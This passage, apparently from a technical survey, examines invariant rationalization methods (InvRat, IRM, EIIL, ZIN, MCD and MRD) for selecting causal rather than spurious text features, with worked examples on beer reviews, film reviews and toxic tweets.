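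P(Y=1 | X₂=1) = (0.9 × 0.58) / (0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.42) ≈ 0.926,

P(Y=0 | X₂=0) = (0.9 × 0.42) / (0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.58) ≈ 0.867.

The two values are 0.912 and 0.883 for the palate sentence. Both are still 0.9 for the smell sentence, so it is the only one of the three that is invariant.

The differences look clear on paper, but training has to find them in the losses. If half the reviews come from each environment, the best possible losses, in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), are:

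| Rationale | Loss without environment | Loss with environment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell sentence | 0.3251 | 0.3251 | 0 |
| Verdict | 0.3239 | 0.3228 | 0.0012 |
| Palate sentence | 0.3248 | 0.3245 | 0.0003 |

The verdict's gap is less than half a percent of its loss. If both predictors were perfectly trained, the standard error of the gap in a batch of 500 reviews would be about 0.0022, nearly twice the gap. A standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would need about 4,100 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting the verdict's gap, and about 16,000 for the same chance of detecting the palate sentence's gap. If the second environment had P(X₁=1) = 0.55, both gaps would shrink to about a quarter of their size, and the test would need about four times as many reviews.

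Overfitting can hide a signal of this size. By the usual large-sample approximation, k extra parameters lower the training loss on n examples by about k/(2n), even if they capture nothing real. Chang and colleagues trained on 10,000 beer reviews, so 23 superfluous parameters in the environment-aware predictor would produce a gap of about 0.0012 for any rationale, including the smell sentence. Neural networks have far more parameters than that. Early stopping reduces this gap but does not guarantee that it is smaller than the signal.

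The extractor's choice also depends on the weight λ. On the pooled data, the verdict is a slightly better predictor than the smell sentence, by 0.00115 nats, so with h(t) = t the extractor selects the smell sentence only if λ is above about 0.99. This threshold is low because the two features predict almost equally well. If the verdict matched the score with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9, its advantage would grow to 0.127 nats, its gap would fall to 0.0006, and λ would have to exceed 200. A weight that large would also multiply the noise in each batch to about 0.32 nats, as large as the smell sentence's entire loss.

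Gu and colleagues (2024) derive a similar requirement for their penalty. For each set of variables, they compare the bias the set introduces with how much that bias varies between environments. The penalty's weight must exceed a threshold set by the largest ratio of the first to the second. A feature that is very predictive and almost stable is therefore the hardest to exclude.

The example is a hard case because the environments differ only in how often the smell is good. If this frequency instead stayed at 0.5, but the verdict matched the score 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, the gap for the verdict would be 0.032 nats. That is about 28 times as large, and the same test would need only about 150 reviews. So the size of the training set matters less than whether the environments change the spurious relation.

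### Invariant features that are not causes

If the extractor can select two sentences, the original pair of environments no longer excludes the verdict. Together, the smell sentence and the verdict leave a loss of 0.179 nats, with a gap of exactly zero. The gap is zero because, once the smell sentence is known, the frequency of favourable smell sentences no longer matters, and the verdict follows the score in the same way in both environments. Under InvRat's objective, selecting the cause and its effect together is therefore better than selecting the cause alone, whatever the value of λ.

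Invariant causal prediction would do better here. With unlimited data, four sets pass its test: the smell sentence alone, and the smell sentence combined with the verdict, the palate sentence, or both. The procedure returns only what all four sets share, which is the smell sentence. InvRat instead looks for the most informative invariant set.

Gu and colleagues give an exact description of this target for fixed variables with no hidden common causes. Apart from degenerate cases, the largest invariant set contains the label's direct causes, any direct effects that the differences between environments leave untouched, and the other direct causes of those effects. A direct effect counts as untouched only if no environment alters it or any other effect of the label on a causal path to it. More varied environments shrink the set until only the direct causes remain. An untouched effect is harmless,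 even useful, as long as new environments differ in the same ways as the training ones. But if reviewers on a new website write their verdicts differently, a model that relies on the verdict will make mistakes that the training data could not have revealed.

The invariance constraint also does not stop an extractor from encoding the label in its selections. If the extractor selects a full stop when the smell sentence is favourable and a comma when it is not, the punctuation mark predicts the score with probability 0.9 in both environments, so the gap is zero. A meaningless rationale can therefore do as well on InvRat's objective as the smell sentence does.

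### The worst-case theorem

Chang and colleagues justify invariant rationales with a theorem about new environments. A predictor learns from some rationale Z in the training environment. An adversary then designs the test environment by choosing how common favourable smell sentences are, how the verdict depends on the smell sentence and the score, and how the palate sentence depends on the other two. The adversary cannot change how the score depends on the smell sentence. According to the theorem, Z = X₁ has the lowest worst-case loss among all subsets of the three features.

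This holds because the adversary can always make the verdict and the palate sentence unrelated to the score. No rationale can then carry more information about the score than the smell sentence, so none can have a lower loss. Nothing the adversary does to the other two affects a predictor that uses only the smell sentence.

In the three-variable example, a predictor that uses only the smell sentence has a loss of 0.325 in every test environment. A predictor that learned from the verdict in the first environment has a worst-case loss of 2.30, when every verdict contradicts the score. A predictor that uses both the smell sentence and the verdict has a loss of 0.179 in training and 1.06 in the worst case.

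The result depends on four premises:

- **The graph is correct.** The smell sentence is a cause of the score, and the environment affects the score only through it. If the reviewer's impression of the beer causes both, an environment in which reviewers describe smells less carefully changes P(Y | X₁), and the smell sentence is no longer invariant.
- **There is enough data.** The training set must reveal the exact probability of each label given the rationale.
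- **The predictor is expressive enough and does not use the environment.** It must be able to represent those probabilities, whichever rationale it receives.
- **Training reaches the global optimum.** The predictor's outputs must equal those probabilities.

Even if all four hold, the theorem does not show that InvRat finds the smell sentence, because it compares rationales by their worst-case loss and not by the invariance objective. The two rankings can differ. For example, the objective ranks the smell sentence and verdict together above the smell sentence alone, whereas the theorem ranks them below it. The theorem also compares eight fixed subsets of three variables, but an actual extractor chooses a new mask for every review, so the theorem does not cover the punctuation code.

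A model designed for the worst case can lose accuracy when the test environment is mild. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give the example of photographs of cows, usually on grass, and camels, usually on sand. If the background matches the animal in 95% of the photographs in one environment and 70% in another, an invariant model does not use the background. But the background could still improve predictions in any new environment where it matches the animal more than half the time.

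The premise about the global optimum is the least realistic. InvRat's losses equal the entropies in its objective only if both predictors are fully trained for the current extractor, but the extractor changes at every step. Chang and colleagues do not prove that the alternating steps converge to the best rationale. The agnostic predictor can also become interlocked with the extractor, as in RNP.

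Gu and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that finding invariant features is NP-hard even for linear models with two environments and exactly known covariances. The hard part is deciding whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all such problems in time polynomial in the number of variables. This is a worst-case result about fixed variables, so a particular dataset may still be easy. Their earlier method, based on gradient descent, performed well in simulations, although they had no proof that it would find the optimum.

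## Where environments come from and what they must reveal

InvRat can reject a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label differs between the training environments. How the data is divided therefore determines which features the method can reject. Researchers have created environments by adding a spurious feature to the data, sorting reviews by how closely their ratings agree, or grouping tweets by their wording.

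### Punctuation planted in film reviews

Chang and colleagues randomly split 25,000 IMDB film reviews, each scored good or bad, into two environments. They then added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review, using one mark to signal a good score and the other a bad one. The mark matched the score 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. In the two halves of the test data it matched only 10% and 30% of the time, so it would mislead any model that had learned to use it.

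RNP selected the planted punctuation in 78.24% of the test reviews and predicted 72.25% of the scores correctly. InvRat never selected it and predicted 87.05% correctly. A model using only the punctuation would have been right just 20% of the time, so RNP's predictor must have relied mostly on other text.

This test is favourable to InvRat because the environments differ only in the strength of the planted correlation, and match rates of 90% and 70% are far enough apart to give the strong signal calculated in the previous section. The experiment shows that InvRat's training can work with suitable environments, but not how to find them in data that nobody has altered.

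### Beer reviews sorted by their ratings

For the beer reviews, Chang and colleagues built the environments from the ratings rather than the brand. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression to predict its rating from those of the other aspects, leaving out the overall rating. They drew 5,000 reviews from the quarter with the smallest errors for the first environment and 5,000 from the next quarter for the second. The ratings agree closely in both environments, but more closely in the first.

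They compared InvRat with RNP and with 3PLAYER, a 2019 extension of RNP. 3PLAYER has an additional network that predicts the label from the complement, and it trains the extractor to leave that network nothing useful. This pushes the extractor to select everything that predicts the label, spurious or not, which is why Chang and colleagues left 3PLAYER out of the punctuation experiment. The F1 scores against the sentence annotations were:

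| Aspect | Words selected | RNP | 3PLAYER | InvRat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10 | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 |
| Appearance | 20 | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
| Appearance | 30 | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
| Aroma | 10 | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| Aroma | 20 | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
| Aroma | 30 | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 |
| Palate | 10 | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 |
| Palate | 20 | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
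| Palate | 30 | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

InvRat has the highest score in eight of the nine rows. Its lead is 39 points for appearance at 20 words but only 3.5 points for palate at 10 words, and 3PLAYER is ahead by 0.2 points for aroma at 10 words. Chang and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the small differences could be noise. InvRat's palate score drops from 48 to 34 when the rationale grows from 20 to 30 words, and its precision from 44% to 27%. Ten extra words can't explain a drop that large if the extractor is still selecting the same passage, so the 20-word and 30-word models had probably learned to select different passages. InvRat's best precision in any row is 58%, so at least two in five selected words were in sentences about something else.

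Chang and colleagues also showed crowdworkers rationales from 400 reviews per aspect, with the rest of each review hidden, and asked which aspect each rationale was about. The workers guessed correctly most often with InvRat's rationales, for every aspect and length. This supports the F1 scores, but both measure whether the rationale is on the right topic. A worker could recognize the topic of a sentence that doesn't indicate the rating.

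There is a problem with the way they sorted the reviews. InvRat assumes that the environment affects the aroma score only through the aroma sentence, but the regression error is calculated from the aroma score itself. Suppose that the score matches the aroma sentence with probability 0.9, that the other ratings match it with probability 0.7, and that the two matches are independent. Given a favourable aroma sentence, the chance of a good score is

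0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) ≈ 95% if the score agrees with the other ratings,

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79% if it doesn't.

If one environment held the reviews that agree and the other held the rest, the aroma sentence would not be invariant. The real environments differ far less, since both come from the half with the closest agreement. The sorting also changes the relation between palate and aroma score much more than it changes the relation that matters, so it still pushes InvRat in the right direction. But a large weight on the invariance penalty would count against the aroma sentence too.

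Like the filter of Lei and colleagues, the sorting requires ratings for the competing aspects. InvRat makes better use of highly correlated reviews, but in this experiment it did not have to identify which features might be spurious.

### Tweets grouped by their wording

Classifiers that detect toxic language often flag harmless tweets because they mention a minority or use African American English. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, applied InvRat to this problem, using about 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. They trained two versions with different environments:

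- The lexical version has four environments: tweets with neutral words for minorities, such as "gay" or "Muslim", tweets with offensive words for minorities, tweets with other swear words, and tweets with none of these. Chuang and colleagues assigned the tweets by matching them against a word list.
- The dialect version also has four: African American English, white-aligned English, Hispanic English and other. An existing topic model assigned the tweets.

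The main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of non-toxic tweets that the model labels toxic. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent. "Word removal" is a baseline that deletes every word on the list before training and testing.

| Model | F1, all tweets | False positives, neutral identity words | Offensive identity words | Other swear words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
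| Ordinary classifier | 91.7 | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
| Word removal | 90.9 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| InvRat, lexical | 91.0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| InvRat, dialect | 91.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

Both versions cut false positives on neutral identity words by more than half. For African American English, the dialect version lowered the false positive rate from 16.9% to 14.0%, but the lexical version raised it to 19.6%. Removing one bias can evidently make another worse if the environments don't expose the second bias.

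Some of the improvement came with more missed toxic tweets. Among tweets with neutral identity words, F1 fell from 90.1 to 85.5 with the lexical version and to 85.9 with the dialect version. When false positives fall, F1 can fall only if the model also catches fewer toxic tweets. The same happened with the dialect version on African American English, where F1 fell from 95.9 to 93.1.

It is also unclear how much the invariance constraint contributed. In the lexical version, the environment is a function of the words in the tweet. If the extractor always selects the listed words, the rationale already reveals the environment, so the environment-aware predictor gains nothing from its extra input and the gap between the predictors is zero. The constraint then doesn't push the extractor to drop the word "gay" and may even push it to keep it. Dialect depends on many words, so a short rationale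 can't fully reveal it. That may be why the dialect version did at least as well in every column.

In the examples that Chuang and colleagues print, the extractor tends to select nothing when a tweet is obviously harmless, such as one about a shark washed up in a street, and the predictor outputs "non-toxic". They suggest that InvRat drops harmless words because these have no stable relation to the label, but an empty rationale can also work as a code for "non-toxic".

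### Choosing models on shifted data

All three experiments needed a rule for choosing among trained models, and each rule used information about the shift the method was supposed to handle.

In the film-review experiment, Chang and colleagues made the planted mark match the score exactly half the time in the validation data, so it was noise. They used validation performance to set the length penalties, the invariance weight λ and the number of training epochs. Any setting that led a model to rely on the mark lowered its validation accuracy. They chose RNP's settings the same way, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but InvRat had more to gain because it has an extra weight to tune. If the mark had been right 80% of the time in the validation data, as it was in the training data, the same procedure would probably have favoured models that used it.

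For the beer reviews, the validation data came from the half with the largest regression errors, where the aspects are less correlated. 3PLAYER had the highest validation accuracy in six of the nine rows and InvRat in only two, with one tie. For appearance at 20 words, 3PLAYER had a validation accuracy of 82.6% and a rationale F1 of 14, while InvRat had 81.3% and 53. The less correlated reviews still contained enough other clues to the score that validation accuracy could not identify the model with the better rationales.

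Chuang and colleagues used the known biases directly. They kept the InvRat models saved during training whose F1 on the development data was within 3% of the best, then chose the one with the fewest false positives on that data. They describe this rule only for InvRat. If they didn't apply it to the ordinary classifier, some of the reduction in false positives comes from the selection rule.

IRM had a similar advantage in its first experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that IRM's creators chose its settings for the coloured digits partly by accuracy on the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings, IRM usually had a much lower test loss than ordinary training, but the IRM model that did best on the training objective was notably worse on the test data than a model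 that always outputs zero.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, cite a large comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ordinary training on images once every method had the same careful model selection. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, still describe well-tuned ordinary training as hard for IRM variants to beat.

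### Too few environments

Even with perfect model selection, a spurious feature can look invariant if there are too few training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves this for a model with two groups of features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The dₑ environmental features have a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label and the environment. The learner sees a mixture of both groups, with unlimited data from E training environments.

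If the mixing is linear, the result depends on a simple count:

- If E > dₑ, then apart from degenerate cases every useful linear solution that meets IRM's constraint uses only the invariant features.
- If E ≤ dₑ and the environments' means are linearly independent, some solution meets the constraint, uses environmental features, and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

A small example shows how the second case arises. Suppose the favourability of the palate text and of the verdict are two numbers, each with variance 1. For good scores, they average 1 and 3 in one environment, and 3 and 1 in the other. For bad scores, the signs are reversed. Each number relates differently to the score in the two environments, but their sum averages 4 for good scores in both. The same predictor from the sum is therefore best in both, and IRM accepts it. In a third environment where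 the numbers average −2 and −2 for good scores, that predictor would be wrong almost every time.

A mask makes this harder. If the extractor selects both passages, InvRat's environment-aware predictor receives them separately and can weight the verdict more heavily in one environment and the palate text in the other, which opens a gap between its loss and that of the environment-agnostic predictor. The extractor could exploit the sum only by encoding it in the selection, which is possible but a stranger solution than the one available to IRM.

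For nonlinear mixing, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only invariant features on almost all training inputs and every feature elsewhere. They draw a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment and let the model switch behaviour outside the balls. The share of training data outside is at most

exp(−dₑ · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 100 environmental features and ε = 2, this is about four in a million. IRM's practical penalty shrinks with the square of that share, so no realistic sample could distinguish this model from a truly invariant one. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every input falls outside the balls, and the model behaves like one trained without any penalty. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, its error rate exceeds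 97% or so.

The theorem proves that such a model exists but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the model can in effect memorize where each one lies. Reviews of two beer brands, by contrast, overlap a great deal because they share most of their vocabulary.

### A penalty that misses the dependence

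Kamath and colleagues found that, even with more environments, a model can satisfy IRM's practical penalty and still depend on a spurious feature, because the penalty checks only the scale of the predictions.

Their example has two binary features and a label, all with values of 1 or −1. The first feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The second disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Training minimizes half the squared error. A model that ignores the second feature predicts 0.8 or −0.8. The best model that passes the scaling check predicts about ±0.96 when the features agree and ±0.29 when they don't, so it relies on the second feature more than an ordinary model does (±0.94 and ±0.45). The losses are:

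| Model | 20% disagreement | 25% disagreement | 90% disagreement (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Uses only the invariant feature | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Passes the scaling check | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The third model passes the check because its errors at the two levels of confidence cancel, and in this example they cancel at every rate of disagreement. Adding training environments with rates below 28% leads to the same model. In experiments with neural networks on coloured digits, the practical version of IRM performed about as badly as ordinary training, but no worse.

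InvRat avoids this flaw. Its environment-aware predictor can change the prediction for each combination of features separately, so it would find the dependence. But the gap in this example would be only about 0.0008 nats, less than the verdict's gap of 0.0012 in the previous section.

Another of their examples does affect InvRat. Each of two features has the same relation to the label in every environment, but no predictor that combines them is invariant. The first feature always has a loss of 0.47, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3 because the second feature is informative more often in some of them. If θ is negative in all the training environments, the second feature has the lower training loss, so both IRM and InvRat would choose it, although its loss can reach 0.50 in other environments.

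Kamath and colleagues also have a more encouraging result. If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and their probabilities depend on some underlying parameter through an analytic (very smooth) function, then almost any two environments are enough to identify every exactly invariant predictor. But if the probabilities are merely continuous in the parameter, even infinitely many training environments can be too few.

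### Inferring the environments

Most datasets have no environment labels. Creager and colleagues proposed to infer them with a method called EIIL, which works in three steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier as a reference model.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the reference model violates invariance as much as possible.
3. Train an invariant model from scratch on those environments.

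If the reference model relies entirely on a spurious feature, the most informative split puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. On the coloured digits, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy without environment labels, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ordinary training. On a dataset of online comments, it raised the accuracy of toxicity predictions for the identity group with the lowest accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, close to the 69.8% of a method given the groups during training. Creager and colleagues again tuned every method on validation data with group labels.

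EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues varied the share of randomly flipped labels in the digit data, which determines whether colour or shape predicts the label better in training. With more than 20% flipped, the reference model learned colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM. With less than 10% flipped, the reference model learned shape, and EIIL failed because it treated shape as the feature to remove.

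Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can avoid some such bet if it has only inputs and labels. Their example has two binary features, where X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ matches it 85% of the time. Two different processes can produce these data:

- X₁ is the cause. X₂ is an effect that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
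- X₂ is the cause. X₁ is an effect that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

When the two environments are pooled in equal parts, each combination of X₁, X₂ and label has the same probability under both processes. A method given only the pooled data must therefore return the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative process exists whenever the spurious features are related to the label.

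In a second digit dataset, built as a test, colour is the cause and shape is spurious. EIIL's test accuracy was 67.2% on the original dataset and 17.8% on the new one. IRM, which had the true environments, reached 66.4% on the original and 84.7% on the new one.

Their own method, ZIN, uses additional information about each example, such as its date or location. It learns to divide the data by this information so that the invariance penalty is as large as possible, and trains the model to keep the penalty small. The penalty compares a shared predictor with one predictor per environment, much as InvRat does. For models that keep or drop whole features, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant features under two main conditions:

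- **The information must not expose the causes.** However ZIN divides the data, the label's relation to the true causes has to stay the same.
- **It must expose every spurious feature.** For each one, some division has to change its relation to the label.

In beer reviews, the brewery or the year of the review might meet the first condition. The reviewer's identity would not, because a harsh reviewer can give a lower score for the same description. The regression error that Chang and colleagues used also fails this condition, because it is an effect of the score.

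The proof also assumes that adding another feature to a spurious one cannot make the penalty vanish. The three-variable beer example violates this assumption, because the verdict's gap vanishes once the smell sentence is also selected. ZIN's guarantee would not cover this example even with ideal information about each review.

How much ZIN helps depends on what the extra information it is given reveals. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognize smiles in photographs of celebrities, where smiling was correlated with gender. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 47.6%. ZIN did no better with one extra attribute, youth, but reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender itself.

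### A spurious feature that is equally strong everywhere

If a spurious feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, no invariance penalty can detect it. Suppose the planted mark in the film-review experiment matched the score 80% of the time in both training environments, instead of 90% in one and 70% in the other. The pooled data would be the same, so RNP would learn the same thing. But knowing the environment would no longer help the environment-aware predictor, so InvRat would be no more likely than RNP to drop the mark.

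The difficulty grows as the environments become more alike. Suppose the words of a review act as one binary feature that matches the score 87% of the time, independently of whether the mark matches it. Using the words alone gives a loss of 0.386 nats, and adding the mark lowers it to 0.296. InvRat drops the mark only if λ times the gap is larger than this reduction of 0.091.

| Match rates of the mark | Gap with words and mark selected | λ needed to drop the mark |
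|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 0.0187 | about 5 |
| 81% and 79% | 0.0002 | about 500 |
| 80% and 80% | 0 | none is large enough |

The gap is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the environments' match rates. If that difference is a tenth as large, the weight must be about a hundred times as large, which also magnifies the sampling noise.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, derive the same limit for a simple network in which the product of two weights determines how strongly the model uses a feature. Let a measure how well the feature predicts the label, γ how much its behaviour varies between environments, and μ the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. With one common type of invariance penalty, of strength λ, the model learns the feature only if

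a² > μ(μ + λγ).

Raising λ eventually removes any feature with γ above zero. If γ is zero, the condition does not depend on λ. Wang and colleagues add that a finite number of training environments does not determine γ without further assumptions, so a feature that looks stable may be unstable.

They also find that IRM's practical penalty works differently from the type in the formula. Near the point where the model barely uses a feature, the penalty shrinks the feature's influence without removing it. At larger strengths, a heavier penalty can make the model rely more on the spurious feature. Their experiments with small networks support this. Penalties there also damaged the useful features sooner with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because random differences between small samples look like differences between environments.

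Large networks can run into the same problem even when the environments differ. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that if the total training loss is at most δ, IRM's penalty in each environment is at most a constant times δ. A model that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore incurs almost no penalty, whatever features it uses. Similarly, InvRat's gap can't exceed the environment-agnostic predictor's loss, because the environment-aware predictor's loss is never negative. If the environment-agnostic predictor memorizes the training rationales, the gap closes even for spurious ones.

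To counter this, Yoshida and Slavakis exaggerate the differences between environments. They combine the penalties from the training environments using weights that sum to one but may be negative, which imitates an environment more extreme than any in the data. In their tests on synthetic data and four image datasets, this beat earlier versions of IRM. But the method can't help if the mark behaves identically in both environments, because their penalties are then equal and every such combination gives the same penalty.

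The missing information then has to come from outside the training data. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's creators, argues that a statement's truth should be judged by whether it stays the same under relevant changes of environment, rather than by its probability under one distribution. Someone still has to decide which changes are relevant. People who read a film review know that replacing its first comma with a full stop doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, but two environments with the same match rate contain no evidence of that.

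## Conditional independence as a selection criterion

When every environment shows the same spurious correlation, a method needs another source of information. In the d-separation paper, Liu and colleagues use the assumption that, in the causal graph, the label has no effect on any part of the text. Their criterion, minimum conditional dependence (MCD, 2023), and a 2024 successor, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), need only reviews and labels. This doesn't contradict the proof by Lin and colleagues that inputs and labels alone can't always identify the causes, because both processes in Lin and colleagues' counterexample include a feature caused by the label, which the assumption rules out.

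### Minimum conditional dependence

InvRat requires that the environment add nothing about the label once the rationale is known. MCD makes the same demand of the complement. With X∖Z for the complement, the condition is

Y ⊥ X∖Z | Z.

Since Z and X∖Z together make up the whole review, the criterion is the same as P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X). Liu and colleagues support it by proving that, if the label has no causal effect on the input, Z contains all of the label's direct causes in the input if and only if Z d-separates X∖Z from the label.

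**If Z d-separates the complement from the label, Z contains the label's direct causes.** Suppose the aroma sentence is a direct cause of the label and the extractor has left it in the complement. The arrow from that sentence to the label has no middle variable, so nothing in Z can block it, and the complement and the label are not d-separated. This half of the proof doesn't need the assumption about the label.

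If Z contains the causes of the label, it separates the label from the features outside Z. This can be shown by examining the arrow next to the label on any path from one of those features to the label.

- If that arrow points into the label, the variable before it is a direct cause and is therefore in Z. The path leaves this variable along an outgoing arrow, so the variable is not a collider, and conditioning on it blocks the path.
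- If the arrow points out of the label, follow the path away from the label. If all the arrows keep pointing away, the feature at the end is an effect of the label, which the assumption forbids. Otherwise two arrows meet at a collider. The collider and its descendants are effects of the label, so none of them is in the text or in Z, and the collider blocks the path.

The second half also holds only if the text contains every direct cause on these paths, so it fails if the beer's actual smell directly influences the score.

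Another gap between the theorem and the criterion is that d-separation implies independence, but not the converse. A sentence can be a direct cause and still add no information, for example because another sentence repeats it. Liu and colleagues infer that Z contains every direct cause because the complement adds nothing, but they don't state the assumption this requires, which is that every arrow in the causal graph produces a measurable dependence.

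### Which loss trains which network

MCD measures the difference between P(Y | X) and P(Y | Z) by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. A single predictor estimates both distributions, and each network has its own objective:

predictor: minimize CE(Y, predictor(Z)) + CE(Y, predictor(X)),

extractor: minimize D(predictor(X) ‖ predictor(Z)) + Ω(M).

CE is cross-entropy and Ω(M) is the usual penalty on length and scattered selections. One round of training goes as follows.

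1. The extractor selects a rationale, and the predictor predicts the label once from the rationale and once from the full review.
2. The two cross-entropies update the predictor only. The length penalty updates the extractor.
3. With the predictor frozen, the extractor selects again, and the divergence between the two new predictions updates the extractor, together with the length penalty.

The cross-entropy on the rationale trains both the extractor and the predictor in RNP, but only the predictor in MCD. MCD's predictor also receives full reviews during training, but it can still predict from the rationale alone afterwards, so MCD keeps the exclusion guarantee.

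Liu and colleagues present MCD as a different criterion from MMI. With a perfectly trained predictor, however, the two have the same solutions. The paper does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the definitions. Averaged over reviews,

D(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z)) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X).

The data fix H(Y | X), so minimizing the divergence means minimizing H(Y | Z), which MMI also does under the same length limit. Any advantage of MCD must therefore come from the training process. One likely reason is that the predictor keeps learning from aroma sentences in full reviews even while the extractor selects palate sentences, which should weaken interlocking.

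The same equation shows that MCD's loss can't rule out a code. If the smell sentence is the label's only cause, the punctuation code that satisfies InvRat's constraint also makes P(Y | Z) equal to P(Y | X), so the divergence is zero. Training seems to avoid such codes, though. In the experiment where the extractor started out encoding palate labels in the first word, MCD reached an F1 of 63.1 against RNP's 8.8. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) proves that predictions from the rationale and from the full input also match at the optimum of a related objective, but a punctuation code can satisfy that equality too.

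### Why penalties can be too weak or too strong

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, object to methods that keep MMI and add a penalty for spurious features. Such methods minimize

L(Z) = L_MMI(Z) + λ · L_penalty(Z).

Their argument is about where gradient descent leads an extractor that starts on the wrong words. The extractor could select a cause, a spurious feature, or noise, meaning text unrelated to the label. MMI gives noise the highest loss and spurious text a lower one, so an extractor that starts on noise can improve by moving to either the cause or the spurious feature. The penalty is meant to prevent the move to the spurious feature.

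The earlier example of taste and smell comments can illustrate this argument with numbers. The MMI loss is 0.47 bits for the smell comments, 0.80 for the taste comments and 1 for noise. Suppose the penalty is 1 for the taste comments and 0 for the other two.

- With λ = 0.1, the taste comments have a total loss of 0.90. That is still below noise, so the extractor can still move from noise to taste.
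- With λ = 0.2, taste and noise have about the same loss, and only a move to smell is an improvement.
- With λ = 10, an extractor that starts on taste lowers its loss by 10.33 if it moves to smell and by 9.80 if it moves to noise. The penalty now accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the two moves look almost equally good.

When several spurious features differ in strength, a single λ can make them all equivalent to noise only if their penalties happen to be in the right proportion.

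This objection is a good reason to expect difficult training, but it doesn't prove that penalties select the wrong feature. In the example, the smell comments have the lowest loss for every λ, so the objection depends on local optima, which Yu and colleagues did find to be a serious problem for rationale models. It also assumes that the extractor picks exactly one of three options at a time, whereas a real one mixes words from all of them.

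### Maximum remaining discrepancy

MRD scores a selection by what its removal does to the rest of the review. If the extractor removes noise or the taste comments, the smell comments are still in the complement and still block the path between taste and label. The label's distribution therefore doesn't change:

P(Y | X∖Z) = P(Y | X) if Z is noise or spurious.

If the extractor removes the smell comments, the distribution does change. Liu and colleagues accordingly maximize the divergence between the two distributions:

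predictor: minimize CE(Y, predictor(X)) + CE(Y, predictor(X∖Z)),

extractor: minimize −D(predictor(X) ‖ predictor(X∖Z)) + Ω(M).

As in MCD, one predictor estimates both distributions, and the cross-entropies don't train the extractor. But the training is now adversarial, because the predictor learns to predict the label from the complement while the extractor learns to leave as little information about the label there as possible.

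For the taste and smell example, the definitions give these values in bits:

| Selected text | MCD loss (lower is better) | MRD discrepancy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0 | 0.33 |
| Taste | 0.33 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.53 | 0 |
| Smell and taste | 0 | 0.53 |
| Smell and noise | 0 | 0.33 |

The first three rows support Liu and colleagues' claim that MRD, unlike MCD, makes spurious features equivalent to noise. An extractor that starts by selecting noise can improve by switching to taste under MCD, but not under MRD.

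The last two rows point to a problem that the paper doesn't discuss. Taste is equivalent to noise only while the smell comments are still in the complement. Once the extractor has selected them, the taste comments are the best remaining clue to the label, and removing them as well raises the discrepancy from 0.33 to 0.53. An MRD extractor that can select more text should therefore add the taste comments, whereas MCD doesn't favor them over noise. Averaged over reviews, the discrepancy equals H(Y | X∖Z) − H(Y | X), so MRD in effect looks for the complement that is least informative about the label. 3PLAYER, which tends to select everything predictive, also tries to make its complement uninformative. Liu and colleagues distinguish MRD from such methods because it relies on the complement alone and has no second objective to balance. That makes it simpler to tune, but a long rationale can still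 include spurious text.

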